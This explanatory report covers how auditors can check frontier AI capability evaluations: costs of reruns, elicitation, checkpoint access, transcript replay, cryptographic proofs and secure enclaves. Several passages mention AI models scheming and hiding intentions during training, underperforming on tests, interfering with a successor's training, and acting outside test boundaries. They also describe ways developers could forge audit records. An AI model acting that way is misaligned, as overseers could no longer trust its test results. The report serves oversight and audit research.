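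On the other side, an attacker won't respect the evaluator's token limit. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a failure of measurement. For a claim about capability, it recommends the strongest credible setup that a capable user would reasonably use. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the means of likely misusers. It is hard to know when to stop, because if the score is still rising at 100 million tokens, someone can always ask for a billion. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the Code also requires companies to include safety margins in their decisions, which helps with this problem. A developer whose model scored 34% and was still improving with more tokens would need a wider margin than one whose model's score had levelled off well below the threshold.

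An exact rerun tests whether the record is accurate, while stronger elicitation tests whether the company was right to rely on it. An auditor with time for both should start with the exact rerun, perhaps on a sample of the exercises, because it also shows that the software works on the auditor's machines. The auditor can then raise the budget, with compaction switched on, before trying a new harness, to see which change moved the score. If there is time for only one approach and the recorded score is below the threshold, stronger elicitation is usually the better choice, because an exact rerun of a weak test can't reveal the most important mistake, which is concluding that a model is below the threshold when it isn't.

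Either approach depends on knowing what the developer tried. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight companies disclosed about how they elicited capabilities from their 2025 models. It found nothing on the subject from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI said it had used custom training, harnesses and prompts for GPT-5 "where relevant", but didn't specify in its system card which tests used them.

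## What a rerun costs and whether the tested model is still available

To repeat a test, an auditor who knows exactly how the developer ran it still needs money and access to the tested model. For the 34% hacking test, cost is a minor problem if the auditor repeats the recorded setup once, but a bigger one if the auditor wants many runs or a much larger token budget. The model may be harder to get than the money, because developers keep changing their models and may no longer serve, or even have, the version they tested.

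### What the tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and they charge less for text the model reads than for text it writes. A single average price is good enough for a first estimate, and the figures below use an illustrative $3 per million tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens in 120 runs of 500 coding tasks, or about 213 million tokens per run. At $3 per million, one run would cost about $640.

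| Rerun | Tokens | Cost at $3 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 coding tasks, one run | 213 million | $640 |
| 500 coding tasks, ten runs | 2.1 billion | $6,400 |
| 100 hacking exercises at 2 million tokens each, one run | 200 million | $600 |
| The same 100 exercises, 45 runs (enough to detect a 2-point gap) | 9 billion | $27,000 |
| 100 hacking exercises at 50 million tokens each, one run | 5 billion | $15,000 |
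| 200 attempts at 100 million tokens each | 20 billion | $60,000 |

The hacking rows assume that every attempt uses its full budget, so the real cost would be somewhat lower. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, which would cost up to $300 at this price.

The $3 figure is reasonable for a mid-priced model. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), agents did forty construction-finance tasks five times each, using about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. Input made up about 97% of the total because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. At Anthropic's list prices, the same tokens would cost about $12 with Claude Haiku 4.5, $35 with Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Opus 4.8, or roughly $1.20, $3.40 and $5.60 per million. Providers often discount text they have already processed, which would lower these figures, while a model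 that reasons at length before answering would raise them.

Some tests have cost much more per token. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. The attempts used about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or about $16 per million tokens. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At $16 per million, the $640 run would cost about $3,400.

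A published dollar figure can be a poor guide to what a rerun will cost. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compared the costs listed on the same leaderboard with estimates that price every agent's tokens in a standard way, and found that the two differed by a factor of up to 11.7. Multiplying the token counts in the developer's log by current prices gives a better estimate.

The harness also affects the price. Hugging Face's survey of evaluation costs, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), reports that on a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and harness cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. If the developer used the expensive combination, the auditor has to pay for it too, because a cheaper harness would make the test a re-elicitation.

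Repeated runs multiply all these costs. The same survey estimates that running all the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000. Developers can easily afford that, but the survey argues that academic groups and government safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. An internal auditor has an advantage because the developer owns or rents the chips and doesn't have to pay its own list price. The main drawback is that other teams can't use those chips during the reruns.

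### Costs that a token count leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues found that getting a single benchmark working could take a person-week before they built shared software for the setup, and that running the attempts one after another could take weeks. Spreading the attempts across hundreds of virtual machines cut the running time to hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows agents up to three hours for each of 77 computer tasks, so a single run could take up to 231 hours of machine time.

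Grading can account for much of the cost of a rerun. PaperBench tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and grades the attempts on 8,316 criteria. According to Hugging Face's survey, the attempts cost about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1 model, and a cheap AI grader adds $66 per paper. Using o1 as the grader would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, which is about twice the cost of the attempts. Human specialists may be slower and more expensive still, and an auditor checking a biology test needs people who can judge whether a protocol would work.

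People also have to read the transcripts. *Transect* (2026) notes that long evaluations now produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens, a growing burden on human evaluators. Reading some of the transcripts before paying for a rerun can save money. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after an expensive set of runs that one harness had leaked data from the test, and they had to throw out its results.

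Some test materials are expensive too. An evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that responsibly testing whether a model can exploit serious, unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about them. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. It loses its value for later tests if the software's maker fixes the flaw or if details reach the next model's training data.

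A dangerous test is also dangerous to rerun. OpenAI has reported that two outside testing partners found incidents in which its models acted outside the intended boundaries of a test. An auditor running a model with reduced safeguards on a rented virtual machine may need stronger isolation than the developer originally used, and that isolation can change how the tools behave.

Tests with people are the hardest to repeat. Suppose a developer recruits 60 volunteers with little laboratory experience, gives half of them access to the model, and measures how many complete a difficult procedure. The volunteers have learned from the first trial, so a second one needs new volunteers, months of work and another ethical review. It usually makes more sense for the auditor to check how the developer assigned people to the two groups, look for participants missing from the final count, and have new experts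 grade the laboratory records without being told which volunteers had the model.

Comparisons with skilled workers are easier to rerun because the auditor may not need to repeat the human part. METR's RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on research-engineering tasks that last up to eight hours. Its human results come from 71 expert attempts, which is up to 568 hours of work. An auditor who only wants to check the model's score can reuse those results after inspecting how METR collected them.

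### Running less of the test

The simplest way to save money is to rerun a random sample of the tasks. An auditor who draws 25 of the 100 hacking exercises cuts the cost from $600 to $150, or from $30,000 to $7,500 if each attempt has 100 million tokens. The auditor should draw the sample after receiving the log, so that nobody can prepare those 25 tasks specially.

Rerunning only 25 exercises gives a less precise result. If the score on the full test has a standard deviation of 3.35 points from run to run, the score on a quarter of it has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. The auditor can compare the new and recorded results on the same 25 exercises, so it doesn't matter whether the sample is unusually hard, but chance alone could still produce a gap of up to about 19 points in either direction. The auditor would probably detect a harness that had cut the score from 60% to 34%, but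 would usually miss one that had cut it from 45% to 34%.

A random sample can also miss the tasks that matter most. If only three of the 100 exercises involve taking over a whole network, a sample of 25 will miss all three about 42% of the time. The auditor can rerun all three and sample from the other 97, as long as the auditor keeps the two results separate or weights them correctly when combining them.

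Most of the cleverer ways to shrink a benchmark serve a purpose other than reperformance. The method in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, meaning those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. According to Hugging Face's survey, this makes agent tests 2 to 3.5 times smaller while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Researchers have cut one knowledge test much further, from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

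An auditor needs the score, though, not just a correct ranking. Running only medium-difficulty tasks also leaves out those that almost no earlier agent could solve, which is where a dangerous new ability would first appear. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found that running only these tasks can also understate the cost of the full test.

Another option is to rerun only the evaluations with results closest to a threshold, where the Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable. If the developer recorded 20 evaluations and three were close, rerunning those three would focus spending on results where a small error could change a decision. But this leaves out any result that looks safe only because the original test was weak, and it lets the developer predict which results nobody will check.

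The auditor can reduce both problems by adding a few randomly chosen evaluations. If the auditor draws three more from the other 17, each of the 17 has about an 18% chance of being rerun. If two of the 17 scores are badly understated, the auditor has about a one-in-three chance of picking at least one of them. That gives little assurance for a single release, but the chance grows over several releases.

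The auditor can also stop a rerun once the answer is clear. If the question is only whether the model passes at least 50 of 100 exercises, a failing result is certain at the 51st failure. If the exercises came in random order, a model that fails 66 of them would reach that point after about 77 attempts on average, which saves almost a quarter of the cost. The auditor then knows which side of the threshold the model is on but has no full score to compare with the record.

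Stopping as soon as the rerun appears to contradict the record is riskier. An auditor who checks the gap between the two after each of five equal batches, using an ordinary 95% band every time, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% for a single check. The auditor can use a wider band to correct for the repeated checks, but has to decide on the number of checks beforehand.

Individual attempts can end early as well. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a program that watches an agent work, predicts whether it will succeed, and stops the attempt once the prediction is certain enough. This could save money, since one run of a software test that includes images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. On three benchmarks, the method used far fewer steps and tokens while largely preserving each agent's score, even for agents that were new to the program.

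For a below-threshold result, the auditor would still have to consider whether attempts stopped early might have succeeded later. Li and colleagues checked progress every 30 minutes and found that 42% of solved tasks were solved after the first hour and 21% after the second. A one-hour limit would have moved one model from fourth place to ninth. They chose their three-hour limit to control cost, so some attempts might have succeeded with more time. A model that recovers unusually well from mistakes is more dangerous, and an early prediction that it will fail is more likely to be wrong. The auditor could pick a random tenth of the attempts due to be stopped, let them run to the end, and count how many succeed.

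### Which model the auditor gets

Developers test several versions of a model before release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, in which Apollo tested "a representative final checkpoint" and compared it with earlier checkpoints and older models. That description is more helpful than the model name alone, but it doesn't establish whether Apollo tested the same near-launch checkpoint as UK AISI and its American counterpart, or the version that customers received.

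The released system usually includes safeguards that the test left out. OpenAI says some outside cyber evaluations use custom configurations with lowered safeguards to measure the underlying ability. If an auditor repeats such a test on the public model, the model may refuse or filters may block its answers, and the score could fall from 34% to 5% even if the original record contains no errors. The auditor needs the internal version, but developers have good reasons not to release it, since criminals could also use a model that helps with hacking on request.

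The system keeps changing after release. UK AISI lists changes that could justify a new test, including model updates, new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for particular fields and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once). These changes can also make an old test impossible to repeat through the public service.

Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind an endpoint, the address that software sends requests to, without telling users. They also found that services that pass requests on to several providers may deliver different quantizations under one name. Quantization stores a model's weights with less numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, and this can change its answers. In another case, OpenAI's interface stopped accepting one setting for its o3 and o4-mini models, which broke several harnesses. An auditor rerunning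 one of those tests afterwards would have had to change the harness before the model could run.

The developer eventually retires the model, which ends the public service but doesn't necessarily delete the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all the models it has publicly released, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise is useful to auditors, but it doesn't give them access. It also doesn't clearly cover a checkpoint that the company tested three weeks before release and then trained further, and the 34% may come from such a checkpoint.

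### What to keep for a later rerun

New York dropped its proposed duty to keep records detailed enough to replicate a test, so what survives depends largely on the developer's own policy. A later rerun needs at least the following:

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The weights, with a cryptographic hash | The auditor tests a different checkpoint with the same name |
| The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens | The model receives the same prompt in a different form, and 2 million tokens cover a different amount of text |
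| The serving configuration: software version, numerical precision, type of chip, sampling settings and safety filters | The score changes although the weights are the same |
| The harness at its exact version, with prompts and software packages | An update changes the agent's behaviour or stops it from working |
| The tool environment: images of the virtual computers and saved copies of outside services | A website or program has changed, and attempts fail for new reasons |
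| The task set and scorer at their exact versions | The auditor runs a corrected or harder test and compares it with the old score |

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and there is no practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The developer should calculate the hash when the test begins and give it to someone outside the team, such as the internal auditors. If the team calculates it only when the auditor asks, the hash could come from any file. A matching hash shows that the auditor has the file the developer hashed, but it doesn't prove that this file produced the recorded answers.

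Task sets need the same care because their makers keep improving them. Li and colleagues kept all 46 tasks from the first version of their benchmark, with the same names and descriptions, but repaired faults in the environments and grading software and raised the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours. Someone who downloads the new version to check an old score could easily miss these changes.

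A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, which costs less than $100 a month in ordinary cloud storage. Securing the weights costs more, since a thief could steal any copy, and a version without refusals would be an especially attractive target. A developer that tests dozens of checkpoints could keep only the ones whose scores it relied on in a decision, leaving far fewer to protect.

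Even a complete archive may not work two years later if the developer has replaced the chips that ran the original test. The developer could save a few harmless prompts with the model's exact answers and token probabilities, and periodically check that the restored system gives nearly the same results. If it doesn't, engineers can look for the cause before anyone pays for 100 hacking attempts.

### How much access outside evaluators need

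An archived model doesn't help outsiders who aren't allowed to use it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Level | Use of the model | Information about the company's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read answers and raw reasoning; use earlier checkpoints and versions without refusal training; switch safety filters on and off | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results and elicitation methods | At least 20 business days |
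| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model, change how it samples tokens, and see token probabilities and filter responses | Detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also see and use the model's internal calculations, and fine-tune it in custom ways | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

AL1 gives an auditor enough use of the model for most reruns, since the auditor can query the right checkpoint with its filters off. But the auditor also has to copy the developer's setup, and the sampling settings come only with AL2, while the harness design and full transcripts come only with AL3. At AL1, the auditor could therefore run a good test of the same ability without being able to repeat the one in the file. Replay needs token probabilities, which are available only from AL2.

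Charnock and colleagues say that companies don't have to offer the same level of access in every respect. An auditor could ask for AL1 use of the model with AL3 information about the tests. The auditor could then rerun the tests faithfully without seeing the model's internal calculations, which someone could use to reconstruct parts of the model. The company would have to share transcripts that may contain dangerous details, but it could let the auditor read them on company premises.

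At AL1, the information may be little more than a yes or no. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. In the PCAOB's terms, such a statement is closer to inquiry than to inspection.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation window before release, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use. This is less of a problem after release, if the developer still offers the old version. The paper calls continued access to superseded models important for independent replication, but none of its three access levels includes it. An auditor who expects to return in a year should have continued access written into the contract.

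### Whether the final checkpoint is the right one to test

Apollo Research objects to relying on tests of the finished model. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents, including a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. By the time outsiders receive a model shortly before its release, the company's staff and software may have been using earlier versions for months. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company in that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

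Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) gives a second reason, which concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and later learn to conceal them. If it also schemed only at well-chosen moments and its reasoning became hard to interpret, tests of the final version could find nothing. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but considers this likely enough to justify looking.

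Apollo describes two ways to test intermediate checkpoints. The evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run and get the results back, or the developer can let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluator can follow up on anything strange. Direct access also gives an auditor better evidence, since results that the developer produces may themselves need checking. Both kinds of testing can happen during training, so they need not delay a release. Apollo has since agreed with OpenAI on a four-month pilot in which six Apollo staff work inside OpenAI.

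The argument is stronger for a model's behaviour than for its capability. A single bad action at an early checkpoint is a finding even if the final model never repeats it. The 34% file, by contrast, supports a decision to release one version, so the released version is the right one to test for that purpose. But if the company had already let employees or automated systems use an earlier checkpoint for months, it also needed a sound capability result for that checkpoint.

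Earlier checkpoints can also help an auditor judge the final score. Suppose a version from a month before release solved 46 of the 100 exercises with the same harness and budget, and the released model solved 34. With a standard deviation of 3.35 points per run, chance would produce a difference of 12 points or more only about 1% of the time. Further training may have damaged the ability, or the model may have learned to refuse more often or to underperform in tests. The auditor can investigate the cause only if the developer kept the earlier weights or transcripts.

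## Experiments in checking saved outputs against the model

Replay checks, token by token, whether the tested checkpoint would have generated the text recorded in the 100 hacking transcripts. An auditor who only reads the transcripts has to trust that the checkpoint generated them. A rerun can't confirm this because it produces 100 new transcripts.

Small numerical differences don't grow as they do in a rerun. If the model would have picked a different token, the auditor notes the disagreement and continues with the recorded one, so at token 5,000 the model still receives the same 4,999 preceding tokens as in the original run.

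Replay also takes less computing time than a rerun, because a model has to write tokens one after another but can process many tokens of existing text at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts it at three to ten times. The saving is probably larger for an agent, because a rerun processes the whole conversation again at every step, whereas a replay can often read the final transcript once. The auditor also needs no virtual computers, since the transcript already contains what the tools returned.

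The simplest check requires the model to reproduce the saved output exactly. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025) gave a model the recorded start of a 792-token answer and had it regenerate the last 50 tokens. This took 2.6 seconds, compared with 32 for the whole answer. But when they generated an answer on one type of graphics chip and checked it on another, text the model had actually generated failed the check.

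### How Token-DiFR scores a transcript

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, allows for near misses. It relies on the way the software draws each token. The model gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit. Many serving programs then add a random number to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and pick the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, so an auditor who knows it can add the same ones and see which token should have won. Here is an invented example with a temperature of 1:

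| Candidate | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| check | 4.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| stop | 2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |

The auditor expects "search". If the transcript has "search" too, the margin is zero. If it has "check", the margin is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "stop", the margin is 3.5, which rounding rarely explains. For a recorded token t, with logits ℓ, random numbers g, temperature T and a cap Δ, the formula is

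$$\text{margin}(t) = \min\left(\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t),\ \Delta\right)$$

The cap keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the result. At temperature zero, token selection uses no random numbers, so the auditor needs no seed and only checks whether the recorded token had the highest logit.

One token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the margins over hundreds or thousands of tokens. To learn what average is normal, the auditor first scores outputs from trusted copies of the model, possibly run on several types of chip. If the developer's transcripts have a clearly higher average, the original run probably differed from its description.

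Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on ordinary chat prompts. They ran some copies correctly and others with a deliberate fault, such as 4-bit quantization of the weights. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. If someone draws one batch of tokens from a correct copy and one from a faulty copy, the AUC is the probability that the faulty batch scores higher. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B:

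| Fault | AUC at 300 tokens | At 3,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit quantization of the weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The paper's headline result is an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens. That figure covers every alarm threshold, including some that would flag many honest runs. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. An audit of the hacking test would have far more text. If the model wrote 3% of the 2 million tokens in each attempt, each transcript would contain 60,000 of the model's tokens, enough to check every transcript separately.

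The small temperature change went undetected because the normal range covered several types of chip, which made it wide. When the checker used the same chips and software as the original run, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Changing the serving software can matter even more. One unaltered copy of this model, run with different software, deviated about as much as the copies with 8-bit working memory.

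An average can also hide a small edit. If someone altered only the 20 tokens in which the model submitted its answer, their capped margins would barely change an average over 60,000 tokens. The auditor should also examine the largest individual margins, although a few large margins occur in correct runs too. In correct runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 10,000 had a finite margin above 1.9.

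The experiments don't test substituting an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which is the substitution that would worry an auditor most. Further training probably changes a model's outputs more than careful quantization does, so Token-DiFR would have a good chance of detecting the substitution. A developer could easily test this on two of its own checkpoints.

### What replay needs from the developer

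Replay requires the weights, the sampling settings, the seed and everything the model read, including hidden instructions. It therefore suits an internal auditor, or an outsider working on the company's premises. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server with its own copy of the weights. They designed it to catch a thief who smuggles weights out of a company inside the model's answers, but an auditor could also use it to check a test without relying on the server that ran it.

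A mistake in the recorded prompt can make an output look as if it came from a different model. Karvonen and colleagues queried five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B and replayed about 500,000 tokens from each. One service scored close to the original model and another close to an 8-bit version, as each had advertised. The other three deviated more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the gap. An auditor would have to rule out such differences before accusing a service of swapping the model.

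Some serving methods need extra records. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them, so the log has to show how the software chose each token. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to replay such text but do not test it. For agents, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) recommends recording every input that can vary. It also notes that some frontier models may not accept a temperature setting, so an outsider may be unable to remove the need for a seed by setting the temperature to zero.

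If the developer didn't save the seeds, the auditor can still measure how improbable the recorded tokens are on average. Detecting faults such as quantization this way takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens, and the check is easy to evade. Karvonen and colleagues reduced detection almost to chance by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until its average matched the original's, although Token-DiFR still detected the same model.

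Repeatable serving software would simplify these checks, because any mismatch would then need an explanation. *EigenAI* (2026), a company's report on its own system, describes 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, with outputs identical down to the logits. *CoRun* got the same tokens and probabilities whether its server handled a prompt alone or with 31 others, though it tested at most eight tokens per prompt.

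### Consistent text and authentic text

A developer can make replay more sensitive by saving some of the model's internal values during the test. The model produces thousands of these values for each token, so Activation-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies them by a random matrix to get a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. The auditor calculates a fingerprint the same way during replay and measures the distance between the two. The method detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 using two tokens, and the auditor doesn't need the seed.

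A matching fingerprint shows only that the model produces the recorded internal values when it processes the text. An engineer who wanted a successful attempt to count as a failure could write a plausible failed attempt by hand, feed it through the real model and save the resulting fingerprints, which would all match. Karvonen and colleagues call such a match proof of reconstructability, as opposed to proof that the model generated the text.

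Token-DiFR gives better protection against this forgery. With a fixed seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three alternatives. Text written by a person, or by the same model with another seed, would differ from the tokens generated with the fixed seed almost at once.

This protection fails if the developer can choose the seed after seeing the results. The developer could run the model on an exercise with 20 different seeds, save a failed attempt and report its seed, and the auditor would find nothing wrong when replaying it. The auditor could prevent this by supplying a seed for each exercise before the test. Even then, the model can write something different with the same seed if a tool responds differently, so the developer could repeat an exercise until the model failed.

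### Proofs for auditors who cannot have the weights

Cryptographers have developed ways to check a model's output without giving the checker the model. These methods start with a commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, much like the hash of a weights file.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, designed for customers of AI companies. The company commits once to its model, and commits to the logits behind each answer. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, then identifies itself and demands proof. The company recalculates the answer at high precision and proves how far the new logits differ from the committed ones. As in replay, it forces the recalculation to follow the recorded choices so that the two runs don't diverge.

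The method targets companies that save money by serving a cheaper model. It assumes that they cheat on at least 10% of requests and can't tell which ones come from the auditor. In a capability test, however, the company knows which requests matter, and altering a few answers might move a score across a threshold. When the company used 8-bit arithmetic, the check caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of individual answers. That rate is enough for someone who audits thousands of requests, but too low for judging 100 attempts one by one.

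*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the model's calculation into pieces. The company commits to the values that pass between the pieces, then proves a random selection of them. In a test with Llama-2-70B, proving three random pieces plus the first and last gave a 1.9% chance of including any given faulty piece in between. The random choice has to come from outside the company, after it has made its commitments. Otherwise the company can keep changing a false value until the selection misses it, which took about 12.5 milliseconds per try in a test with the small model GPT-2.

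Lim and Yong's proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, not the original model. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the two versions had the same most likely next token only about 85% of the time. As Lim and Yong point out, a proof of the whole-number version's calculation is not evidence that the original model ever ran.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) works with the arithmetic that the deployed model uses and keeps the weights secret. The proof shows that the company holds a calculation that fits its committed model and produced the answer. It doesn't show when or on which machine the calculation was run. With the default settings, an answer would still pass if just under half of its generated tokens broke the sampling rule. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know which model a company is selling, but an auditor would need much stricter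 settings because an agent's result can depend on a single word. Song estimates that these settings would cost up to 6.6 times as much.

### Running the evaluation in secure hardware

The developer can also run the original test in an enclave, a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. Some processors can create an enclave and sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software inside. In *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), the enclave runs a benchmark and publishes the score with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. An auditor can then be fairly sure that this checkpoint got this score on this test. The model's hash would also reveal if the developer had mixed up two checkpoints.

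This approach is the closest to practical use, as the costs show:

| Method | Extra cost | Largest model tested | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation fingerprints | About 0.3 to 7 bytes of storage per token | 30 billion parameters | That the model wrote the text in the first place |
| IMMACULATE | Up to 1% slower serving; a proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the answer | 70 billion | Intel's enclave, which produced the proofs in the prototype |
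| Sampled layerwise proofs | 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 pieces | 70 billion | The unproved pieces and the whole-number version |
| FlashProve-Next | 7.5 minutes for one proof | 0.6 billion in the main test | That the company committed to the right model |
| Secure hardware | 1% to 3% on recent chips | 397 billion | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software in the enclave |

The 70-billion-parameter proof used a model with room for only eight tokens, and the 21 minutes exclude the calculation itself, which took 97% of the total time. A hacking transcript with tens of thousands of tokens is far beyond what this proof demonstrated.

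The overhead of secure hardware has fallen quickly. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors and put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but this figure matches their run without an enclave. Their listed prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 with the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, imply a ratio of about 48. Newer graphics chips have protection built in. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the 1% to 3% slowdown shown in the table, although with standard software settings it was 30% to 40%. They work for a company in this business, and they tested speed, not whether the protection holds. On an older chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay and advises measuring each model separately.

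### How genuine transcripts can still mislead

All these methods check the model's computation, but much of what can go wrong in a capability evaluation happens outside it. In a replay, the tools' output is part of the input text, so the replay doesn't check whether it was correct. If a broken network scanner reported that every port was closed, the model's response to that report would still match. A transcript cut off just before the model submitted the right flag would also match, because every token up to that point is genuine.

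Replay can't reveal runs that the developer threw away, and neither can an attestation that the developer doesn't publish. Neither method detects weak elicitation. An enclave can prove which scoring code ran inside it, but that code may contain a bug.

Replay is therefore most useful alongside other checks. Once it has shown that the transcripts are genuine, the auditor can rely on them more when looking for refusals and tool failures.

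### What developers have tried

No developer is publicly known to have used replay to audit a recorded capability result. An Anthropic employee co-wrote both the Token-DiFR paper and the paper on stolen weights, so at least one large developer knows the method well.

The nearest real case is a new test in secure hardware, which Google and several partners described in November 2026 in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, inside an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with secret prompts from the industry group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of prompts. The setup hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators. In a 2024 trial, UK AISI and Anthropic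 had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

The pilot tested whether the model would produce harmful content and did not try to confirm an earlier score. The evaluators also had to trust Google in several ways. Part of the code that ran the model stayed secret because replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew about this and accepted it. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, so a developer who started it for a capability audit could stop a run that was going badly. Trask and colleagues say that computing cost is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort.

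## Cases in which outsiders reran published evaluations

Some outsiders who reran a developer's published evaluation got a score within a point of the original, while others got one that differed from it by more than 30 points. Nearly all of these cases involve public benchmarks and released models, which outsiders can access. Large discrepancies are also more likely to be reported than matches, so the cases help explain why scores differ but are a poor basis for estimating how often they do. They provide only indirect evidence about confidential tests of unreleased checkpoints.

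### The o3 score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored "a shade over 25%" when OpenAI demonstrated it in December 2024, and that earlier leading models had scored less than 2%. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch's possible explanations, quoted by BusinessGhana, were that OpenAI had used a stronger harness or more computing power, or had run a different version of the test, with 180 problems instead of Epoch's 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a prerelease o3 on its own reasoning benchmark, added that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation found the released model significantly worse than the preview.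 OpenAI's account is compatible with this. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that scores above 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and a staff member later said that the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed.

Neither organisation appears to have tested these causes separately, but the scores help narrow them down. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 180, a model that solved the same 45 would score at least 15.5%. In that case, the change of problems alone could not explain a score of 10%, so the model, the harness or the computing power must also have contributed.

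In December, OpenAI had published a lower-bound score as well as its headline figure. Epoch's result matched the lower bound, and the dispute was about the headline figure. If OpenAI had published both figures with their settings, Epoch could have said immediately which one it had confirmed.

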